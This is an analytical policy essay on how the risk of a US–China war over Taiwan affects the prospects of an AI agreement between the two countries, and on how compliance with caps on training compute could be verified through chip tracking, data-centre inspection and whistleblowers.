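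The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, also assessed China's readiness. It concluded that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining ways to take the island by "brute force", according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) later presented this assessment of readiness as one of intent, describing it as a projection that Beijing wanted to take Taiwan by force as early as 2027. The Pentagon appears not to have published its 2026 report by early December.

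### What American officials think China intends

General Mike Minihan, then head of the US Air Force's transport and refuelling command, made the boldest forecast in a memo to his officers that leaked in January 2023: "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." He reasoned that Xi had secured a third term, that Taiwan's 2024 election would give Xi a pretext, and that the American election that year would distract Washington. The Pentagon said his comments did not represent its view. Minihan cited no intelligence and turned out to be wrong, but this does not undermine Burns's assessment, because Burns had not predicted a war.

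In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. Fox News noted that the agencies' 2024 and 2025 assessments had described China's growing ability to invade without stating its intentions. The new judgement is compatible with Xi's readiness order and, as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Intelligence*, contradicts only a widespread interpretation of what Burns had said. Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that China was developing the ability to seize Taiwan and would probably seek to prepare the way for peaceful unification.

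The word "currently" matters because the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says its assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year", so it offers little reassurance about 2028. Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News that intentions "can change in a New York second" and that China's military spending is a better guide. Sadler is right that building an army takes longer than making a decision. But China would have to gather ships, troops and supplies on the coast before invading Taiwan, so there would probably be some warning even if the decision were sudden.

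In October 2026 Reuters reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (carried by The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028*, 2026). Its anonymous sources, who were two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, also said that Xi had not withdrawn his 2027 readiness goal. None gave a probability. In formal American intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. Officials speaking to a reporter need not follow that scale, so they could have meant anything from a remote risk to a serious one.

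### What American forces plan for

Later that month General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, told a conference in Honolulu that the Davidson window was "still valid". He described it as "snapping the chalk line to say we need to be ready by this date", according to The American Legion's *U.S. Army Pacific plans for possibility of war over Taiwan next year* (2026). His command has moved equipment and rotating troops to the island chains nearest China because it assumes that China will be able to seize Taiwan in 2027 and might intend to.

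Clark's remark is not new evidence about China, because he had been Davidson's chief of staff and helped prepare the 2021 testimony, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). He also stressed that he was setting a deadline for his own forces. Other American behaviour suggests less urgency. Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in late 2025 that the United States was still building airstrips, ports and bases in the Pacific at a peacetime pace. Trump has also held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip".

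### Why the expected date has moved

The officials who spoke to Reuters gave two main reasons for thinking that China would wait. One was Xi's purge of the PLA. Investigations and expulsions have cut the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. The officials believed that the PLA had achieved less in 2025 than it intended and was dissatisfied with its readiness. Amanda Hsiao of the consulting firm Eurasia Group went further in March 2026, telling Yang in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* that by purging its top officers China had in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years.

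Purges could also make war more likely in the longer run. New commanders will gain experience, but they may be less willing than their predecessors to tell Xi that an invasion would fail. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, describes the November 2026 findings of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission concluded that the purges had concentrated military authority in China more than at any time since Mao Zedong, and that the PLA was still making steady progress towards its 2027 goal. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reads the Pentagon's 2025 report as also showing progress despite the purges. These judgements are somewhat more alarming than those of Reuters' sources, but both could be right, since an army can acquire ships and missiles on schedule while its commanders struggle to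 use them together.

The officials' other reason was Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028. Some Chinese officials hope it will produce a government more open to unification. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party champions Taiwan's separate identity, and if it won a fourth consecutive term, Beijing might increasingly consider using force. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" in that case. Jiji Press' *中国、対日圧力を多角化* reports that the commission also thinks the next 24 months could determine relations between China and Taiwan for years. The American estimates have therefore postponed the period of greatest danger by about a year.

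Recent wars have given China reasons both to delay an invasion and to hurry. *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that Xi has learned from Russia's failures in Ukraine to avoid a long conflict. One of Reuters' sources said China had drawn the same lesson from the war in Iran and wanted any invasion to be fast. An official quoted by Taipei Times (2026) said recent conflicts had also shocked Chinese leaders by exposing weaknesses in their equipment. But the Iran war has also eroded American military capabilities, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The American lead over China on the institute's index of power in Asia fell from 6.7 points in 2025 to 5.3 in 2026, the smallest since the index began in 2018 (The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia’s power balance*).

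These estimates all concern an invasion, but a war could also start over a blockade. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the commission saw no sign of an imminent attack in 2025 but relayed warnings from American and Taiwanese officers that the PLA could begin a blockade within "a matter of hours". In 2026 the commission warned that China might restrict shipping or impose a blockade if China gave up on political methods. American or Taiwanese ships might then try to break through, which could lead to war. The chance of war before 2028 is therefore higher than the chance of an invasion by then.

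### Beijing's reply and the charge of political motives

China rejects these assessments. In 2021 it accused Davidson of trying to "hype up" the threat to increase American defence spending, according to Taipei Times (2021). Its foreign ministry gave a similar reply in March 2026, even though the American agencies had just said that China was not planning to invade. After Clark's speech, a defence ministry spokesman said that when and how to settle the Taiwan question was entirely a matter for the Chinese people (世界新聞網's *2027年之前陸犯台威脅依舊 美部署印太*). AmCham Taiwan's *The New Context of U.S.-Taiwan Security Cooperation* (2026) points out that Beijing has never publicly set a deadline. That is weak evidence of its plans, because a government preparing a surprise attack would not announce a date, and one with no such plan might also stay vague to deter Taiwan from declaring independence.

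The charge about budgets has some basis. Minutes before Davidson gave his warning, Sullivan asked him whether he needed the full $4.6 billion requested for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a programme to strengthen American forces in the region, and Davidson said he did. In 2026 Michael Studeman, a retired American admiral who once ran intelligence for the same command, insisted that the Davidson window still stood while he urged Taiwan's legislature to pass a defence budget of about $40 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-U.S. intelligence chief urges 'haste' in Taiwan's defense budget review*. But officers who sincerely feared a war would also ask for more money. The budget motive explains why 2027 became so popular better than it explains Burns's claim about a particular order.

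Other critics suspect that the 2026 assessment was too mild. The Star noted that it came as Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone towards China, and that the public version did not explain its reasoning. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that it understated China's strategy towards Taiwan. Political pressure may have influenced the assessment, but the timing does not prove it, and Hsiao reached a conclusion similar to the assessment's from the purges, which are public. Dennis Blair, who once held Davidson's command, had also told reporters in June 2025 that he saw 2027 as "just one date", and that American and Taiwanese forces would be stronger relative to the PLA by then.

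### How the expectation of war affects restraint

Under the formula linking war risk to compliance, a shorter expected future makes cheating more tempting, but a brief period of danger weakens compliance much less than a permanent one. Suppose the risk of war is 20 per cent next year and 2 per cent in every year after that. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, an agreement could deter cheating worth up to 3.3 years of the agreement's benefits, compared with 4.0 years if the risk were 2 per cent throughout and 0.95 if it were 20 per cent every year. An agreement on AI could therefore still be worth keeping if the danger really is concentrated around 2028, but the prospects are much worse if both governments expect the danger to return after every Taiwanese election.

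The gain from cheating would also rise as war approached. Gabbard told senators that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions. A government that expects to fight in 2028 will value such abilities far more in 2027 than in 2030. But armed forces need time to test new software and train people to use it, so a secret training run that finished just before a war might contribute little to the fighting. Many military systems, such as drones that recognise vehicles, also do not need a frontier model. Governments might therefore be less tempted to break a compute cap than a rule about human control, which would slow both armed forces in a war that might be decided within days. AI that finds software flaws could also help hackers such as Volt Typhoon extend the access they already have.

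American preparations also affect China's estimate of the risk. Clark may see his deployments as deterring an attack, but Chinese officers could read them as a sign that Washington expects to fight. An AI agreement could also collapse without a war. If Trump approved the delayed arms package, Beijing might suspend talks on AI, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of arms sales.

### Data centres and chip factories as targets

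To check a cap on training compute, each government would probably have to tell the other where its large data centres are. Officials who feared war might see this as handing over a list of targets. The fear is reasonable, because Amazon said in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the Iran war. But satellites can already find most very large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A declaration would reveal more if it showed which sites served the armed forces, how they got backup power, or where smaller facilities were. Negotiators could leave most of this out, but inspectors might still learn it during a visit.

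The most important target may be the Taiwanese factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's AI chips. By common estimates, Taiwan produces about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC has begun to make some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona, but its American plants could not soon replace those in Taiwan. An invasion could destroy the Taiwanese factories, and a blockade could stop them by cutting off imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts.

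The United States would initially keep its advantage in computing power during a war, because chips already in data centres would keep working for years. But it would lose most of its supply of new chips. China would lose some of its supply too, since the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle mostly come from the same Taiwanese factories, but it could still get less advanced chips from domestic makers. If the fighting or the blockade lasted, China might narrow the gap because American computing power had stopped growing.

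American leaders might agree to pause large training runs if they were confident of staying ahead after a Chinese breach. This dependence on Taiwan weakens that assurance, because a blockade would make it harder for them to expand again. It also gives both countries a reason not to fight, because war would damage both their economies and AI industries. That reason will weaken for Washington as more chip production moves to Arizona, and for Beijing as its own chips improve.

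### Would states sabotage each other's AI?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will use force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, at the time. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

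Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have reason to fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If one state seemed about to build it, a rival would expect either to be dominated by that state or to suffer when the state lost control of the AI. Both outcomes would threaten the rival's survival, so it would act before the AI was built. It might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each government would know this, neither would dare to race for a monopoly. The three writers think this deterrent already exists in a rough form. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let others see enough of their projects to avoid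 attacks based on false alarms.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A government can recognise a missile strike, but it would have to guess when a rival's AI had become too dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, emphasised how hard it is to see progress inside a laboratory. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubted that sabotage would work reliably, since the victim could repair the damage or continue elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's project or an exact line that it must not cross.

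Even an uncertain threat of attack can make a government cautious, but there is little historical evidence that one nuclear power would attack another. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out Soviet leaders about putting joint pressure on China, but they showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month, and the United States still did not attack, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran was much weaker than China is today.

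Sabotage through cyberattacks is more plausible, because the attacker can stay hidden and no one has to die. A delay of a few months could matter when China's best models are about seven months behind America's. Sabotage would also be easier to consider if war over Taiwan already seemed close, because the attacker would have less to lose by provoking a conflict. For China, a blockade of Taiwan might even act as a crude form of sabotage by cutting off the supply of American AI chips.

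The sabotage argument gives each government a reason to seek an agreement, because agreed limits are safer than attacks on each other's data centres. But it also gives each a reason to hide its projects and spread them over many sites, which would make the limits harder to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to remain visible and vulnerable, whereas a government that expected war would want to hide and protect its own.

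### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

Fear of war might also push rivals into an agreement. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages took about 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, their first hotline. That August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

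The crisis gave both leaders a stronger motive to agree, but they still disagreed about inspections. Negotiators had been discussing a complete test ban since 1958. After the crisis the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. The two countries therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

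The arms race continued. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union, which had felt humiliated by its retreat from Cuba, increased its number of long-range missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to more than 1,000 by 1970. The superpowers did not agree to limit such missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

A year before the Cuban crisis, fear of war helped to end a pause in nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed its tests in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. France's tests, which began in 1960, and the Soviet military's wish to try out new weapons also contributed. But timing seems to matter, because in 1961 both sides were preparing for a war that might still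 come, while in 1963 they had survived a crisis and wanted to avoid another.

The closest US–China case followed a similar pattern. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area. Soon afterwards the two governments agreed on a hotline between their leaders and on the 1998 maritime talks, but China also began adding more quickly to the missiles and ships it would need to keep American carriers away. A new Taiwan crisis that ended peacefully might lead to a better AI incident channel, or to a ban on some conduct that each side could detect from its own territory. It would be much less likely to produce a cap on training compute, because the side that had backed down would want more AI for the next confrontation.

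## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government that distrusts its rival can still sign an agreement if checks would catch most cheating in time. Most proposed checks on AI rely on hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power can be measured and that only a few companies have much of it. How well such checks would work depends mainly on how much hardware cheating would require.

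### How big a secret training run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, but it spends part of a real training run waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for useful work. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need some 32,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run takes about 45 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

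*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training, and the ceilings differ enormously. The same calculation shows what inspectors would have to find under each one.

| Smallest banned run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Proposals with this ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 2 |
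| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 1 |

A developer trying to cheat could reduce these figures by training more slowly or using better algorithms. Spreading the 10²⁶ run over a year would require only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could reach the same level with an eighth of the compute, or about 4,000 chips and 5.6 MW for a 90-day run.

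The developer could also split the work among ten sites, each with 3,200 chips and drawing 4.5 MW. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which slows training, but newer methods need less of this traffic. Splitting a run makes each building harder to notice but doesn't reduce the total number of chips, so inspectors who kept a good count of chips could still detect it. Better algorithms are a worse problem because they reduce the number of chips needed as well as making the buildings harder to notice.

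### Looking for data centres from outside

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but small data centres are harder to identify than large ones because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and may fill only 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have a row of large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

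Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because it comes from one piece of open-source software, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a determined state could put chips underground or in a factory with its own heavy cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 45 MW run.

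Electricity records could also help identify suspect data centres, which draw a lot of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so the records alone would not prove a violation. Inspectors would also have to sort through many legitimate data centres. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. A violator could generate its own power, and a cheating government may control the utilities that supply the records.

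Both methods exist today, but neither can show whether a data centre is carrying out a forbidden training run or answering customers' questions. They are most useful for checking a list of declared sites. If satellite images show a large data centre that isn't on the list, its owner would need to explain why it wasn't declared.

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. However, China also makes its own AI chips, and counting those would require access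 to Chinese factories.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 10²⁶ run needs about 3 per cent of that million. The untraced chips include smuggled ones, which China might be reluctant to declare because that would expose its suppliers. A registry would therefore be weakest when the agreement began and improve as old chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

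Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, concludes that software could do this fairly cheaply on existing types of chip. The method is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

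A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing, and it fails if the chip is switched off or disconnected. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also make another machine respond in its place. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar estimates that such checks could be in use within about a year, though they would reveal little while chips were in transit or storage. She proposes the checks for American export controls but thinks an AI agreement could use them later.

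On-site inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare serial numbers with the registry and look at how the machines are connected. Avellar considers such visits effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections are cheaper, but the host could stage them or fake the footage with AI. Even in person, inspectors see only what is there that day, so they would need seals, permanent cameras or the right to arrive at short notice.

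The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with verification measures. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed each of the agency's tools and found that some would carry over to AI while others depend on the properties of nuclear material. For example, IAEA inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium by wiping a surface long after the work has stopped. A deleted training run leaves no such residue, so someone has to keep records during the run.

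### Checking what the chips have computed

The basic design for such records comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model made by Google's DeepMind. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask which declared run each snapshot came from. They would then repeat a small part of that run to see whether it produced matching weights. Monitoring of the chip supply would ensure that no chips were missing from the pool.

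Random sampling greatly reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to check. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 3.2 per cent chance of having been used in the run. If inspectors check 100 chips, they have a 1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent, chance of finding at least one that was. This calculation assumes that every chip used in the run still holds evidence of it, and sampling declared chips cannot detect the use of undeclared ones.

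Shavit presented this as a set of problems to solve rather than a finished system. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and many more have been sold since. The method also cannot detect small training runs or the copying of a finished model.

Inspectors could repeat part of a training run with relatively few chips. One per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 chip-days, or about 320 chips for 90 days. But even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same program can give slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide forbidden work within them.

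A successful repeat confirms what the developer declared but proves nothing about work it left out. To find undeclared work, inspectors have to account for all the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has nine million chip-days in 90 days. The operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would compare the total with readings from power meters. If the comparison were accurate to 5 per cent, inspectors could miss 450,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They could therefore miss a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, though they would catch one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

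Training is also getting harder to tell apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. Making those attempts looks much like answering customers, so power readings alone would not be enough to check compliance with an agreement that banned training but let companies keep serving customers.

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, placed on every link between the data centre and the outside world, that turns the traffic into hashes. These are short codes that change if even one bit of the data changes but do not reveal the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and later pick some of them, demanding the matching data from the operator, who has stored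 it. A secure facility then checks that data against the declared work. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the size of the data centre.

The device has to stop the operator from sneaking out results where the hashes would miss them, such as in the timing of messages or unused parts of their address labels. It sends each message on at a controlled time and overwrites those parts with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design still requires guards to make sure nobody installs a hidden transmitter or carries out a disk. It also doesn't prevent a secret training run inside the building, though it does prevent the operator from removing the result.

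By mid-2026 some of these ideas were being tested on hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the rack's work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's arrangement should produce more convincing evidence, because Amodo has a commercial interest in the field. But tests on a few racks don't show whether the checks would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips controlled by a hostile government.

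### People who know about the cheating

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and guards, any of whom could report it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a report, because a government can choose loyal people and intimidate them all at once.

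Whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but whistleblowers need a safe way to report and some protection afterwards. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret data centre would risk prosecution for espionage, and so might an American who disclosed classified work to China. An agreement could require both countries to make such reports legal and could offer asylum to the people who make them. It would be hard to know whether either government would honour these terms until someone made a report. Inspectors could also interview staff chosen at random, though they would need to be able to tell when people were lying.

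Spies and hackers would go on gathering intelligence whatever the agreement said. They might find a site that other checks had missed, but a government may not want to reveal how it knows. Private companies could help by publishing evidence that governments would rather keep secret, as cyber-security firms did with the 2015 hacking pledge.

### How soon the checks could be ready

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine most of these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, and that combining the layers would compensate for failures in individual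 ones. If three independent layers each caught half of all cheating, together they would catch 87.5 per cent.

That independence would be hard to achieve. Taps and power meters work only at data centres the inspectors know about, so detecting a hidden site would depend mostly on chip counts, employees and spies. The effectiveness of methods based on people is the hardest to estimate, but Baker and colleagues say these methods could start with little preparation. They also say that a state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers had made substantial progress.

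Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They think existing hardware is enough to check some agreements, and that robust checks on data centres could be possible within a few years. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risk, warns in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that after an AI disaster Trump would want to be certain China had stopped, and that the technology to give him that confidence does not exist today. The two views are compatible, but Harris's is more relevant if a crisis forces the two governments to negotiate within weeks.

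The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would require monitoring of runs above 10²². Countries would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, and the rules would apply to clusters as small as 16 H100s. If inspectors could not be sure what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

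Switching chips off is a crude but effective answer to imperfect monitoring, since a chip without power cannot train anything. It would be very expensive, because the owners would lose the use of hardware worth billions of dollars. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call the plan technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, though they accept that the political will is missing and that new methods of AI development could weaken it.

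Their claim is doubtful for chips that never enter the monitored data centres. A training run just above MIRI's ceiling needs about 320 chips for 90 days, and a million chips may be unaccounted for, so inspectors would have to find nearly all of them. The plan is more convincing as a way to stop the much larger runs that frontier models have needed so far.

### Inspecting a data centre without learning its secrets

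The transparency–security trade-off is severe for AI because one data centre may serve a bank, a laboratory and an army. The War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* argues that even narrow reports can reveal a lot. A weekly count of chips in use might show when a company starts a new model, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for war. The other side can also store the reports and study them later with better AI. The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the host check exactly what the inspectors collect and keep. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a powerful state.

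Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one way to check compliance. A company runs its work in private, on hardware that produces hashes the inspectors can trust. Later it takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The hashes show that the data are genuine, and a program that both sides have read line by line tests whether the work followed the rules. The inspectors see the verdict but not the data. The company doesn't see the tests, so it cannot train its model to pass them or learn any dangerous knowledge they contain.

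Parts of a system for checking compliance already work. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a demonstration with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute in which the parties inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably secure enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it with state secrets because its designers were not trying to keep out a power like the United States or China.

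Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and both governments would have to trust whoever made its equipment. China suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device from Huawei. Taking a device apart would not prove it safe, because a manufacturer can hide a change deep inside a chip. Cankaya and colleagues would avoid this problem by giving each side its own processors. Glass splitters, which contain no software to corrupt, would copy the light in a fibre so that the host could see every hash the inspectors receive and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The governments could also borrow a method from nuclear inspections, in which one side supplies several identical devices and the other picks at random which to use and which to take apart.

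Developing verification equipment jointly would help more than either side's assurances. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show that their methods for checking limits on underground tests worked. The nearest AI equivalent so far is a paper on how the United States and China could develop equipment that both would trust, published in November 2026 by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with help from governments and companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Washington to speed up such work now, so that the option exists if it is needed. This seems sensible even for a government that expects no agreement, because the work costs little compared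 with AI development and does not commit either country to a limit.

### What each kind of agreement leaves to check

A warning channel needs few checks. After an incident, each side can compare the other's account with what its own companies and security firms saw. A harder problem is that a government may itself not know about an incident. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides responsibility for them among several agencies. Until both countries require companies to report, a government that stays silent on the channel could be either hiding an incident or unaware of it.

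A promise to keep humans in control of weapons leaves very little to inspect. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests some ways to check. Inspectors could open a weapon to see whether it contains AI chips and what they control. They could record a hash of its software to detect later changes, or attach a sensor that monitors the faint radio signals from its electronics. All of these methods require access to the weapon, which armed forces are very unlikely to give, and a software update during a war could undo what inspectors had verified.

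Even full access would not show whether an officer had merely approved a computer's recommendation. The Shenzhen understanding is even harder to check because, as Udinmwen notes, the two governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. They could exchange their military rules and describe how they train officers, which would clarify their intentions but not verify compliance.

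Shared testing is more promising because the neutral data centre would suit it well. Inspectors could test a model there, keep a hash of its weights and later check that the company was offering customers the same model. They would not know whether the company had a better model that it used only internally.

National regulators have some of the access needed to check compliance. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside American laboratories with the same access as employees. Either arrangement could reveal a hidden model, but the Chinese rules do not cover models that are never released to the public. In both cases, the other country would be relying on reports from people it did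 not choose.

A cap on training compute gives inspectors the most to check. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, a secret run that exceeded it would need 320,000 chips and the power of a medium-sized power station, and several methods would have a good chance of finding it. A cap of 10²⁶ would require both a chip registry and inspections of known data centres, and would still depend partly on intelligence to find hidden ones. At 10²⁵ or below, much would depend on how many chips had gone uncounted. As algorithms improved, the two countries would also have to keep lowering the cap, perhaps to a level that inspectors could not enforce.

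### After a finding of cheating

Many alarms would be false. Suppose China has a 10 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring would raise an alarm in 80 per cent of years when it cheated and 5 per cent of years when it complied. After an alarm, the probability that China is cheating is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. That justifies an urgent inspection but hardly justifies ending the agreement. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 97 per cent.

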